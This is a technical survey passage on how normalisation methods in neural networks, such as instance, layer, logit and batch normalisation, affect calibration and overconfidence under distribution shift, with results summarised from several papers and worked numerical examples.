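In the extreme case, the window doesn't vary at all, so its scale comes entirely from the small constant ε. If ε is 0.00001, the scale is √0.00001, or about 0.003, and the model multiplies its predicted variance by 0.00001.

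Suppose a stopped machine gives a constant reading, and the network outputs a scaled variance of 1, which is a predictive standard deviation of 0.00316 in the original units. If the machine starts and the reading jumps by 1, the error is 316 predictive standard deviations. To forecast the jump, the network would have to output 316, although its outputs are usually around 1.

A constant window becomes a row of zeros, so the network could in principle learn to output a very large scaled variance for such windows, but only if the training data included enough start-ups. The zeros are also the same whether the machine is stopped or running at a steady load.

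Bouaziz, Ostertag and Demasles (2026) encountered this failure in *World Models for Cross-Machine CNC Transfer under Partial Sensor Overlap*. They trained a network on sensor readings from one computer-controlled milling machine and tested it, without further training, on another. The first machine had 17 sensor channels, and the second had ten of them. The network used 32 seconds of readings and the commands to the machine to predict a mean and a variance for each channel up to 16 seconds ahead.

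Bouaziz and colleagues compared two versions of the network. Both standardised every channel with constants from the source machine's training data, and one also applied reversible instance normalisation to each window. The versions had the same parameters and used the same three random seeds. The researchers fixed the protocol before the comparison and did not use the target results to select anything.

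The table gives averages over the three runs. Coverage is the share of readings that fell inside the model's 90% intervals, so the ideal is 0.90. The negative log-likelihood penalises large errors and variances that are too large or too small, so lower is better.

| Machine and measure | Fixed constants only | With reversible instance normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Source: root-mean-square error | 0.819 | 0.766 |
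| Source: coverage of 90% intervals | 0.776 | 0.865 |
| Source: negative log-likelihood | 3.02 | 1.49 |
| Target: root-mean-square error | 0.555 | 0.495 |
| Target: coverage of 90% intervals | 0.953 | 0.874 |
| Target: negative log-likelihood | 0.89 | 20.6 |

On the source machine, per-window scaling improved both accuracy and calibration. On the target machine it again improved accuracy, most of all on channels whose level differed between the machines. The error for the Z-axis motor current fell from 0.84 to 0.20, while the error for the spindle current rose from 0.37 to 0.43. But the negative log-likelihood rose in every run, from at most 2.1 without per-window scaling to between 15 and 24 with it.

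The coverage figures are less alarming than Bouaziz and colleagues' description of the calibration as broken. Coverage of 0.874 is slightly too low, and 0.953 is too high by a larger margin. Most of the intervals must therefore have remained reasonable, while a minority of predictions were severely overconfident. In one run, 11.5% of the predictions had the smallest variance the output layer allowed, compared with none in the matching run without per-window scaling. The worst channels were spindle torque, spindle current and two power readings. Bouaziz and colleagues trace the failure to channels that stay constant for the whole window just before a start-up.

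This is the most direct evidence that per-input normalisation can cause overconfidence on unfamiliar data, because the two versions differed only in that normalisation. However, it comes from one pair of machines, and the new machine also has different dynamics, so the shift isn't purely a covariate shift. The explanation fits the pattern across channels, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not confirm it by correcting the scale and retesting.

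Forecasting benchmarks can miss the problem. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* removed constant windows from its datasets, partly because dividing by a variance of zero makes the scaled values extremely large.

### Counting with layer normalisation

Layer normalisation removes each input's scale and doesn't restore it, so a network that needs an absolute quantity has to encode it in a form that survives the layer. Ouellette, Pfister and Jud (2023) tested this in *Counting and Algorithmic Generalization with Transformers*, using networks that receive a grid of coloured cells and must output, for each cell, how many cells have the same colour. The training grids are at most 6 × 6. Larger test grids change the inputs but not the rule, which makes this a clean case of covariate shift.

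Ouellette and colleagues started from a one-layer transformer without layer normalisation or attention softmax. They then restored layer normalisation in one of two places. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Network | 6 × 6 grid | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layer normalisation, no softmax | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Layer normalisation after attention | 99.97 | 80.9 | 30.2 |
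| Layer normalisation after the feed-forward step | 97.5 | 40.5 | 28.3 |
| Standard transformer, with both and softmax | 32.5 | 25.4 | 31.1 |

Softmax is a separate reason the standard transformer failed even on grids of the training size. It makes the attention weights sum to 1, so if a cell attends equally to N cells of its own colour, each has a weight of 1/N and the total is the same whatever N is. The middle rows of the table isolate the effect of layer normalisation.

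Those networks learned to pass the count through the layer, but this worked only near the training range. The learned scale γ can turn a normalised value into a large count if the standard deviation of the layer's input stays at a suitable value. On 12 × 12 grids, predictions were mostly correct when this standard deviation was close to 0.001 and mostly wrong when it was higher. Ouellette and colleagues conclude that the network learned to hold the variance roughly constant on the training data and couldn't do so on larger grids.

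Another possibility is that the network learned to shrink its values until the layer preserved most of the differences in amplitude. At a standard deviation of 0.001, the variance is 0.000001, so an ε of 0.00001 would be ten times larger and would have this effect. Larger counts produce larger values, which the layer begins to normalise. A tenfold increase in the input's standard deviation, from 0.001 to 0.01, increases the output only about threefold.

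Ouellette and colleagues also trained small networks to copy five numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, then tested them on numbers between −1 and 1. The mean squared error was 0.00008 without layer normalisation and 0.115 when it was applied after the output. For comparison, always answering zero would give an error of about 0.33.

These experiments show that layer normalisation can hide a quantity and so reduce accuracy under covariate shift. The networks did not output confidence estimates, so the results don't show whether they would have been overconfident. The mechanism suggests that a model has little basis for lowering its confidence when it can't detect that a count is outside its training range.

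### Normalising the size of a predicted scene

Normalising a model's output during training can also leave an error out of its confidence. Deng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models*, examined seven networks that reconstruct a scene from images. For each pixel, these networks predict a point in space and a confidence C. The usual training loss for one pixel is

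C · e − α log C

where e is the distance between the predicted and the true point and α is a fixed constant. For a group of pixels with the same confidence, the loss is smallest when C equals α divided by their mean error. One can therefore read α/C as the error the network claims to make. Across 168 combinations of network, dataset and output, the median discrepancy between actual and claimed error was a factor of 2.4, and the errors were usually larger than claimed.

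Training normalises the overall size of the predicted scene, not the input images or the hidden activations. Before computing the error e, it divides the true points by their mean distance from the origin, and the predicted points by either their own mean distance or that of the true points. If a network predicts a room that is 10% too large throughout, dividing the predicted points by their own mean distance removes the error, whereas dividing them by the true points' mean distance leaves an average error of 0.1.

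Deng and colleagues attribute 55 to 64% of the overconfidence on ScanNet, a collection of indoor scans, to the choice of which mean distance to divide by. The figure comes from one network, MASt3R, on ScanNet's training split, and covers the four groups of pixels with the highest confidence. With the weights unchanged, the errors were 2.5 to 5.9 times as large as the network's confidence implied with division by the true mean distance, and 1.1 to 2.1 times as large with division by the prediction's own.

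The share appears to be the proportional fall in this ratio, since a fall from 2.5 to 1.1 is 56% and a fall from 5.9 to 2.1 is 64%. Because a perfectly calibrated network would have a ratio of 1, the falls can also be measured as shares of the excess above 1, which gives about 93% and 78%.

This result indicates that MASt3R's confidence didn't fully reflect errors in overall size, which count under only one of the two scoring methods. It gives no evidence that scaling the inputs hid variance information from the network.

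Unfamiliar scenes also caused overconfidence when the normalisation stayed the same. For the network MonST3R, the ratio of actual to claimed error was 1.38 on scenes it had trained on and 2.34 on new scenes from the same datasets. For another network, St4RTrack, the ratio rose from 0.98 to 6.05. When Deng and colleagues trained a fresh confidence output for one of the networks, it became calibrated on the training images but remained overconfident on others, so incomplete training doesn't explain the overconfidence.

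### Putting the mean and scale back

The simplest remedy for per-window scaling would be to give the network μₓ and σₓ as two extra inputs. In the ceiling example, the network could then tell the two cases apart by their window means, 5 and 97. But this would also expose the network to the shift again, since it would have to handle means and scales it never received in training. Reversible normalisation was so accurate on electricity use because it avoided this. *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization* argues that robust forecasts probably have to depend on the original statistics, but treats a general way of restoring them as an open problem.

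*Non-stationary Transformers* (2022) restores the statistics inside the attention step. Attention compares time steps by multiplying two sets of numbers derived from the window, called queries and keys. If these are linear functions of the window, dividing the window by σₓ divides the part of each score that depends on its shape by σₓ². The method therefore corrects the scores before softmax turns them into weights:

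weights = softmax((τ · Q′K′ᵀ + 1Δᵀ) / √d)

Q′ and K′ are the queries and keys from the scaled window, and d is their length. Small networks compute the factor τ from the original window and its standard deviation, and the offsets Δ from the original window and its mean. Suppose two time steps have scores of 2 and 1 after division by √d. Without the correction, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. With τ = 4, which corresponds to a window standard deviation of 2, the weights become 0.98 and 0.02.

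The full method, which combines per-window scaling with this correction, cut the mean squared error of three transformer forecasters by 47 to 49%. That figure includes the benefit of the scaling, and it doesn't measure calibration. *TTCD* (2026) uses the same kind of attention to find causal relations in time series. It reports that attention alone can't fully recover what scaling removes, and adds a separate network to learn the correction factors.

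There is a little evidence that scale information can improve calibration. For MASt3R, Deng and colleagues divided each claimed error by the overall size of the scene the network had predicted, so the scale came from the prediction rather than the input. Dividing by scene size closed about half the gap between a correction based on confidence alone and one fitted to each scene's true answers. They measured this gap by how many new scenes had close to the intended share of errors inside the model's intervals.

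Bouaziz and colleagues propose a lower limit on the scale to handle constant windows, but they have not tested it. With a limit of 0.1 training-set standard deviations, the model would multiply the variance for a constant window by 0.01 instead of 0.00001. In the start-up example, the jump of 1 would be 10 predictive standard deviations instead of 316. The model would still be overconfident, but the error's contribution to the negative log-likelihood would fall from about 50,000 to 50. Windows with standard deviations below the limit would also keep their differences in amplitude, because the model would divide them all by the same number.

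They also propose leaving nearly constant windows unscaled, or using per-window scaling only for the mean and predicting the variance in training-set units. Predicting the variance separately would remove the fixed link between a window's amplitude and its predicted uncertainty, but the network would have to learn from the data how the two are related.

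## Feature and logit size as a signal of confidence

Most classifiers have no separate variance output, but the overall size of their logits similarly indicates how confident they are. Normalising that size during training can make a network less confident on unfamiliar inputs, the opposite of what we would expect from the general claim about scaling.

### Length and direction

Any logit vector f splits into a length and a direction:

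f = ‖f‖ · f̂, where ‖f‖ = √(f₁² + … + f_K²) and f̂ has length 1

The logits in the earlier softmax example (2, 1 and 0) have length 2.24 and direction (0.894, 0.447, 0). In the table, the direction stays fixed and the length varies. The last two columns give the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class.

| Logits | Length | Confidence in class 1 | Loss if class 1 is correct | Loss if class 2 is correct |
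|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 1.12 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.18 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 2.24 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 4.47 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 8, 4, 0 | 8.94 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

The network predicts class 1 in every row. Each doubling lowers the loss if that prediction is correct and raises it if it's wrong. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, training can therefore keep lowering the loss by making the logits larger, without improving any predictions. The weights in the maximum-margin example grew without limit for the same reason.

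Wei, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*, measured logit length in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. The average was 12.80 on CIFAR-10 images and 10.91 on images of house numbers, which belong to none of the network's classes. In the direction used above, those lengths give confidences of 99.7% and 99.2%, so the drop in length on unfamiliar images barely lowers the confidence.

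### Fixing the length of the logits in training

Wei and colleagues' remedy, logit normalisation, divides the logits by their own length before computing the training loss:

loss = −log softmax(f / (τ‖f‖)) for the correct class

The constant τ sets the length of the logit vector used in the loss. Wei and colleagues chose τ = 0.04 for CIFAR-10, which gives a length of 25. Because this length is fixed, lengthening the raw logits has no effect on the loss, and training can lower the loss only by turning the vector towards the correct class. The fixed length has to be fairly large, because with τ = 1 a ten-class network could never exceed 45% confidence and its loss could never fall below 0.80.

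After training, Wei and colleagues compute confidence from the raw logits, so logit length affects it again. To test whether this confidence separates familiar from unfamiliar images, they set a threshold that accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images and counted how many unfamiliar images also passed. The table gives the average result over six collections of unfamiliar images, and the logit lengths on CIFAR-10 and the house numbers.

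| Training loss | Length, CIFAR-10 | Length, house numbers | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| Logit normalisation | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

Shortening the logits doesn't help by itself. In the middle row, a penalty shortened them by a similar factor on both kinds of image, and detection got worse. Logit normalisation made the logit vectors three times as long on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. Multiplying all of its logits by 8.65 would bring the familiar length back to 12.80 and the unfamiliar length to 4.24. For a logit vector in the direction used above, confidence on the unfamiliar image would then be 85% instead of 99.2%.

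Accuracy on CIFAR-10 hardly changed (94.75% with cross-entropy, 94.69% with logit normalisation). On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 79.8% to 58.5%.

The raw probabilities were nevertheless badly calibrated. On ordinary CIFAR-10 test images the calibration error was 67%, against 3.2% for cross-entropy. The network was underconfident, because it was right 95% of the time but a vector of ten logits with length 1.48 can't give a confidence above about 35%. Temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant fitted on held-out data, cut the error to 0.41%, slightly lower than the 0.66% for cross-entropy with the same method.

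A network can be good at detection but poorly calibrated, because detection depends only on how it ranks images by confidence. Images under covariate shift, unlike the house numbers, still have correct labels, so confidence should fall only as far as accuracy does. Wei and colleagues report results for detection and for calibration on ordinary images, but not for calibration under covariate shift.

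### Normalising the features instead

A linear layer computes the logits, Wz + b, from the last hidden layer's feature vector z, so longer feature vectors generally produce longer logit vectors. *T2FNorm* (Regmi, Panthi and colleagues, 2023) therefore fixes the length of the features rather than the logits. It divides z by τ‖z‖ with τ = 0.1, which gives every feature vector a length of 10, both in training and when the network chooses a class. To decide whether an image is unfamiliar, it divides z by τ alone, which preserves the differences in length between images.

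In a ResNet-18 trained this way on CIFAR-10, familiar images had feature vectors about six times as long as unfamiliar ones (0.90 against 0.15 before scaling). With cross-entropy alone, the lengths were 6.16 and 5.43. The share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar fell from 53.4% to 19.7%, compared with 22.1% for logit normalisation in the same tests. Accuracy was 94.9%, against 94.8% with cross-entropy alone.

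Regmi and colleagues also tried normalising the features during scoring. The share of unfamiliar images accepted rose from 19.7% to 48.7%, most of the way back to the ordinary network's figure. They explain that normalising stretches the short feature vectors of unfamiliar images to the same length as those of familiar ones. Both tests used the same trained weights, so the increase comes entirely from discarding the length during scoring.

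Familiar images get longer vectors even though the loss ignores length. Regmi and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network learns features specific to the training classes, which stay close to zero when an image lacks them. Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, add that the training updates can also lengthen the vectors. A loss that ignores length has a gradient at right angles to the vector, and a step in that direction always makes the vector longer. For example, a step of 0.1 from a vector of length 1 gives a length of 1.005. Training takes many such steps, all on familiar images.

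This can't be the whole explanation, because each training step changes weights that all images share. Haas and colleagues leave the exact mechanism to future work. In their networks, normalisation made the familiar vectors longer than in ordinary training, while in Regmi and colleagues' networks it made them shorter. In both cases, it increased the ratio of familiar to unfamiliar lengths.

### Neural collapse

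Haas and colleagues attribute the uninformative length of feature vectors in ordinary networks to neural collapse. Late in training, the feature vectors of each class converge towards a single point, and the class averages end up equally long and separated by equal angles. Cross-entropy reaches its lower bound only in this arrangement. If training pushes every feature vector towards the same length, that length carries little information about the individual image.

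They tested the idea by comparing feature lengths on four kinds of input: CIFAR-10 images, images of house numbers, CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels, and pure noise. In an ordinary ResNet-18, the average lengths were almost the same for all four. When features were normalised to length 1 during training ("L2 normalisation"), their lengths before the normalisation step were much greater for CIFAR-10 images than for the other inputs. Length alone then separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with a score of 0.974, against 0.778 for the ordinary network, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The normalised network was about one percentage point less accurate, though it trained for 60 passes through the data instead of 350.

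With normalisation, feature length also became a better guide to errors on images like those used in training. When Haas and colleagues grouped the CIFAR-10 test images by feature length, accuracy rose almost steadily with length in the normalised network, apart from nine images with very short vectors. The trend was noisier in the ordinary network. Calibration needs a score that tracks accuracy, but these images were not shifted.

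An earlier study from the same group, *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), shows that out-of-distribution detection can work without feature length. It normalised the features in both training and use, then measured how close each image's features were to those of the training classes. Across 15 ResNet-18 networks trained for 60 passes, the average score on house numbers was 0.938, against 0.915 for ordinary networks trained for 350 passes. The worst network scored 0.924 with normalisation and 0.877 without. For ResNet-50, normalisation again improved the worst score but slightly lowered the average, from 0.955 to 0.945.

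With the length fixed, only the angles between feature vectors can separate the classes, and collapse happens sooner. After 60 passes, the ratio of within-class to between-class spread was 0.17 with normalisation and 2.69 without. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) similarly found that normalised features spread more evenly over the sphere.

Whether collapse itself improves detection is less clear. *Inducing Early Neural Collapse* reports a strong correlation between collapse and detection during training (−0.89 for a measure that falls as collapse proceeds), but the correlation disappears when only epochs 150 to 350 are included. Nearly everything improves early in training, so the overall correlation is weak evidence that collapse causes better detection. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) found that adding a loss to pull each class's features together made detection worse,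 while L2 normalisation without that loss worked well.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, found that stronger neural collapse in a layer improves out-of-distribution detection but makes the layer's features generalise less well to new data. If that holds under covariate shift, a method that strengthens collapse could help a model detect unfamiliar inputs but make it classify them less accurately.

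*Neural Collapse Dynamics* (2026) gives some evidence that training fixes feature length. For a given model and dataset, the average length at the onset of collapse varied by less than 8%, and it returned to the same value after the researchers rescaled the features over a tenfold range. But an average doesn't show how much the length differs between images.

### Training the length to respond to shift

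Tian, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *A Geometric Perspective towards Neural Calibration via Sensitivity Decomposition*, measured calibration on corrupted images and attribute poor calibration under shift to feature length responding too little to the shift. During training on CIFAR-100, they compared clean and noisy images by feature length and by the angle between the features and the class weights. The angles separated the two sets more as training went on, but the lengths stayed similar. Calibration error rose most while the lengths were growing and the angles hardly changed. This is a correlation, though the arithmetic of softmax makes a causal link plausible.

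Their method splits the feature length into a part that depends on the image and a fixed offset:

‖z‖ = ‖Δz‖ + C

They treat the angle in a similar way, which leads to a new formula for the logit of class k:

logit = ‖w_k‖ · (‖Δz‖ + β) / α · cos Δφ_k

Here w_k is the weight vector for class k, and Δφ_k is its angle to the features. The network learns α and β along with its weights, and a penalty keeps α close to 1. The offset β can make the training logits large by itself, so ‖Δz‖ can still differ between images.

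A large offset would still keep confidence high on shifted images, so Tian and colleagues make two changes after training. They first lower β to a value β′ that gives good calibration on ordinary held-out images. They then shrink the offset further for images with short vectors:

length in use = (‖Δz‖ + β′ · (1 − e^(−c‖Δz‖))) / α

Suppose α is 1, β is 9, and ‖Δz‖ is 1 for a clean image and 0.3 for a corrupted one. The total lengths are 10 and 9.3, so the corruption has little effect. Lowering the offset to 4 gives 5 and 4.3. With c = 2.3, the last step gives 4.6 and 2.3, and the corrupted image's logits are half as long as the clean image's, if the angles are equal. (The paper's text sets c so that images one standard deviation below the average length keep 90% of the offset, but its printed formula would leave them only 10%.)

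The table compares a wide residual network using this method with a plain one and with an ensemble, on the corrupted versions of both datasets.

| Corrupted data | Measure | Plain network | Tian and colleagues' method | Ensemble of plain networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 72.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Calibration error | 0.153 | 0.067 | 0.087 |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 50.5% | 49.8% | 54.1% |
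| CIFAR-100 | Calibration error | 0.239 | 0.081 | 0.138 |

Accuracy changed little, so the improvement over the plain network comes almost entirely from changes in confidence. The figures for the plain network and the ensemble come from an earlier paper, but Tian and colleagues found the same pattern with their own ResNet-50 on corrupted CIFAR-10, where calibration error fell from 0.170 to 0.057 while accuracy stayed at about 76%. Some of this gain may come from lowering β on ordinary images, which reduces confidence everywhere.

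The learned lengths did respond to corruption, however. The average was 0.73 on clean images, where accuracy was 95%. It fell to 0.52 in fog (89%), 0.39 under reduced contrast (75%) and 0.28 under Gaussian noise (47%). The correlation between length and accuracy was 0.9 across the corruptions, though pixelated images had almost the same average length as foggy ones and an accuracy of only 76%.

### Fixing the length in training or in use

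Logit normalisation and T2FNorm remove vector length from the training loss, whereas Tian and colleagues want length to matter more. The two approaches are compatible because both address the same fault in ordinary networks, which produce vectors almost as long for unfamiliar inputs as for familiar ones. Normalising in the loss removes the incentive to lengthen every vector, and length can then signal unfamiliarity if the network still uses it after training. Layer normalisation just before the classifier would hold the length constant after training too, so any such signal would have to come from the vectors before that layer.

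Tian and colleagues also tried removing the feature length from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network after training, by scaling each feature vector to length 1. Accuracy stayed at 95.4%, but they report that calibration error rose from 0.025 to 0.893. The second figure can't be right. With ten classes, confidence is at least 0.1, so at that accuracy the error can't exceed about 0.85. The error should still be large, because vectors of length 1 give logits too small for high confidence.

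Most of this damage on ordinary images comes from the choice of length. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* set the logits of trained CIFAR-10 networks to a more suitable constant length. The calibration error of a cross-entropy network rose only from 3.3% to 4.8%, and that of a network trained with logit normalisation fell from 58.7% to 4.1%. Discarding the differences in length therefore does little harm when the test images resemble the training images, but the harm appears on unfamiliar images, as in Regmi and colleagues' test. Temperature scaling avoids this harm because dividing all logits by the same constant preserves their relative lengths.

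The same paper retested logit normalisation on larger datasets, separating unfamiliar images that resemble the training classes ("near") from those that don't ("far"). Each cell gives the share of unfamiliar images accepted, first with cross-entropy and then with logit normalisation.

| Training data | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% → 29.3% | 31.7% → 13.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% → 62.9% | 58.7% → 53.6% |
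| ImageNet, 200 classes | 54.8% → 56.5% | 35.4% → 26.1% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 65.7% → 68.6% | 51.5% → 31.3% |

Logit normalisation helped with images far from the training data on every dataset, but with nearer images only on CIFAR-10. It may therefore help less under covariate shift, where the images still show the training classes. It also lowered accuracy slightly and concentrated the features in a few dominant directions.

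The paper's own variant divides the logits by the average distance from the features to the boundaries between the predicted class and the others. On the 1,000-class dataset, it accepted 64.5% of near images and 27.7% of far ones. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the calibration error was 1.8% with this division and 26.7% with raw logits. Doubling the features roughly doubles the distance to each boundary, so the division also removes most of the effect of feature length, and the result depends mainly on direction.

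These retests used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. Haas and colleagues also tried L2 normalisation on two newer designs, ConvNeXt and a compact vision transformer. They report that it can work on all five of their architectures, but only for some combinations of model and dataset. Those tests concern detection, and apparently nobody has tested whether length-based methods improve calibration on corrupted images for such architectures.

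## Stored batch statistics and their replacement at prediction time

In prediction mode, batch normalisation passes a shift on to the later layers, and this may cause the network's overconfidence. Suppose a hidden unit had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training but has mean 3 and standard deviation 2 on shifted inputs. The stored statistics are still 0 and 1, so the layer leaves the values unchanged, and the next layer must extrapolate from values that were rare in training.

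Suppose the next layer doubles this unit's value to get the logit for a yes-or-no question. In training, a value one standard deviation above the mean gave a logit of 2 and a confidence of 88%. On the shifted inputs, the corresponding value of 5 gives a logit of 10 and a confidence of 99.995%. Even an average value now gives 99.8% instead of 50%. On this account, the variance information reaches the later layers, but nothing in training determined how they should respond to it.

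The main evidence comes from *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, by Nado, Padhy and colleagues. They recorded the outputs of the batch normalisation layers in a ResNet-20 on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images. With stored statistics, activations on corrupted images moved outside their training range, and many logits were larger. For the last hidden layer, they fitted one normal distribution to the training activations and another to the activations under each corruption. The Brier score was worse when the two distributions were further apart. This score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer (1 for the right class, 0 for the others).

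This correlation is weak evidence by itself. Heavier corruption shifts the activations further and also destroys more of the image, so the two correlated quantities could worsen together without one causing the other. Replacing the statistics is a better test because it changes the activations but not the images or the weights.

### How the replacement works

Prediction-time batch normalisation processes a batch of unlabelled inputs as follows:

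1. At the first batch normalisation layer, compute each channel's mean and variance over all the images and positions in the batch.
2. Normalise the channel with these values instead of the stored ones, then apply the learned scale and offset as usual.
3. Pass the result on and do the same at the next such layer, whose statistics therefore already reflect the earlier corrections.

In the example, the layer subtracts 3 and divides by 2, which restores the confidences of 88% and 50%. The method needs no labels and changes no weights, but each prediction depends on which other inputs are in the batch. Nado and colleagues largely avoided this by computing the statistics on the first batch of each corruption and reusing them for the remaining batches, which reduced performance only slightly.

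On CIFAR-10-C, with batches of 500 images, batch statistics improved calibration, and the severity of the corruption hardly affected an ensemble of ten networks that used them. At the highest severity, batches of 100 images gave nearly all the benefit. Results on ImageNet-C were similar, although calibration error rose slightly again with batches larger than 100 while accuracy and the Brier score kept improving. On a dataset of online advertisements, using batch statistics slowed the decline in performance as the researchers randomised more features.

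In one exception, on ImageNet-C, batch statistics gave the ensemble its best accuracy and Brier score but a higher calibration error. Nado and colleagues suspect that the number of confidence bins is responsible for the higher error. The ensemble might also have become underconfident, since averaging and batch statistics can both lower confidence.

### Better accuracy or lower confidence?

Calibration error can fall because the network becomes more accurate or because it becomes less confident. Only a fall in confidence would show that the network responds to the shift. In *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, Burns and Steinhardt (2021) measured both accuracy and calibration error after replacing the stored statistics with those of the whole unlabelled test set. This older version of the method is called adaptive batch normalisation.

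Each cell in the table gives two percentages, the first with stored statistics and the second with new ones. The last column adds the calibration error to the accuracy. This sum equals the mean confidence if the network is overconfident at every confidence level, and otherwise is an upper limit on it.

| Test images | Accuracy | Calibration error | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 → 83.6 | 21.5 → 11.3 | 93.8 → 94.9 |
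| TinyImageNet-C (200 classes) | 24.7 → 40.1 | 25.0 → 15.2 | 49.7 → 55.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 → 46.9 | 12.0 → 5.2 | 50.1 → 52.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet (altered textures) | 7.1 → 10.2 | 30.9 → 12.9 | 38.0 → 23.1 |
| ImageNetV2 (newly collected photographs) | 63.2 → 60.9 | 10.6 → 10.3 | 73.8 → 71.2 |

Replacing the stored statistics apparently hardly changed the network's confidence on CIFAR-10-C, and calibration improved because accuracy rose towards that confidence. The network was still about as confident as its 94.8% accuracy on clean images would warrant, but it classified only 83.6% of the corrupted images correctly. This is consistent with the concern that new statistics erase evidence of the shift.

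Stylized ImageNet is an exception. Accuracy rose by only 3 points, while confidence apparently fell by 15. Nado and colleagues found much the same on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers get them wrong. Switching from stored to batch statistics raised accuracy only from 1.80% to 1.87% but reduced the calibration error from 0.407 to 0.290, so almost all of the improvement in calibration must have come from lower confidence. Discarding the mean and variance of a shifted batch can therefore make a network less confident, as the extrapolation account predicts.

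Nado and colleagues also suggest why confidence doesn't return to its level on clean images. Replacing the statistics doesn't correct the correlations between features, and the covariance of the last hidden layer still differed between training and corrupted images afterwards. Some evidence of the shift therefore reaches the later layers, at a scale they can handle. On ImageNet-C, their ResNet-50 was slightly less confident with batch statistics than with stored ones, and more accurate at each level of confidence.

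Using batch statistics in a single normalisation layer can help or harm, depending on the rest of the network. When Nado and colleagues used them only in the last normalisation layer of a ResNet-20, the network did noticeably worse than with stored statistics throughout. But a ResNet-20 with just one normalisation layer, immediately before the classifier, kept most of the gain in calibration from batch statistics. The last layer apparently can't undo errors that have built up through earlier layers with stored statistics.

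### Other normalisation layers

Nado and colleagues replaced the batch normalisation layers with other kinds and retuned each network. A network with no normalisation layers did well on clean images but deteriorated on CIFAR-10-C much as one with stored statistics did. Extrapolation can explain this, because a network without normalisation also passes the shift on.

Instance normalisation improved calibration considerably but reduced accuracy. In one version it had a lower calibration error than prediction-time batch normalisation. This counts against the general claim, because instance normalisation removes the contrast of each image, which should worsen calibration if the claim is true.

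That version used an unusually large ε of 0.1. With a variance of 1, the layer passes on about 9% of any small change in amplitude, so it didn't remove the cue completely. A large ε also shrinks the activations, which by itself tends to reduce confidence. Nado and colleagues compare the denominator in batch normalisation to the temperature in temperature scaling, except that the denominator adapts to each batch. In networks with batch normalisation, they found that raising ε at prediction time noticeably improved calibration on clean test images, but accuracy collapsed when they raised it more than a hundredfold.

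### Mixing old and new statistics

The mean and variance of a small batch are noisy. For independent, normally distributed values with a standard deviation of 1, the mean of eight values is typically off by 0.35 and their variance by about half. With 100 values, the errors are about 0.10 and 14%. Convolutional layers reduce the noise by pooling many positions per image, but neighbouring positions are so similar that they add much less information than separate images would.

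Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, therefore mixed the stored statistics with those of the batch:

mean = N/(N + n) · stored mean + n/(N + n) · batch mean

The variance follows the same rule. Here n is the number of images in the batch, and N sets how many images the stored statistics count for. With N = 16 and n = 8, the stored statistics have a weight of two thirds. For the unit in the earlier example, the mixed mean is 1 and the mixed variance is 2, so after normalisation the unit's mean and standard deviation are both about 1.4, instead of 3 and 2.

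Schneider and colleagues used the mean corruption error, which divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an early image network, and averages the results. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, it was 76.7% with stored statistics, 71.4% when these were mixed with statistics from one image, and 65.0% when they were mixed with statistics from eight. It was 62.2% with statistics from the full set of 50,000 images. Without the stored statistics in the mixture, about eight images were needed to match the original network. All 25 of the standard pretrained networks they tested improved, typically by around 10 points. They measured accuracy but did not measure calibration.

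The best mixture depends on the size of the shift. If a channel's mean has moved by d and its standard deviation is σ, the weight on the batch mean that minimises the expected squared error is

d² / (d² + σ²/n)

For a batch of eight and a standard deviation of 2, the weight is 95% if the mean has moved by 3 and 2% if it has moved by 0.1. *Higher-Order Asymptotics of Test-Time Adaptation for Batch Normalization Statistics* (2025) derives a more exact rule that also accounts for skewness. In practice, the shift in the mean, d, is unknown and has to be estimated from the batch.

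But an accurate estimate of the new statistics doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. In *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, You, Li and Zhao (2021) tested networks on kinds of picture absent from their training data, such as sketches for a network trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons. Completely replacing the stored statistics lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks: from 77.2% to 57.9% on VLCS, from 85.3% to 83.7% on PACS and from 66.5% to 63.9% on Office-Home. Accuracy on Office-Home fell even with batches of 200, so noisy estimates are unlikely to be the main reason.

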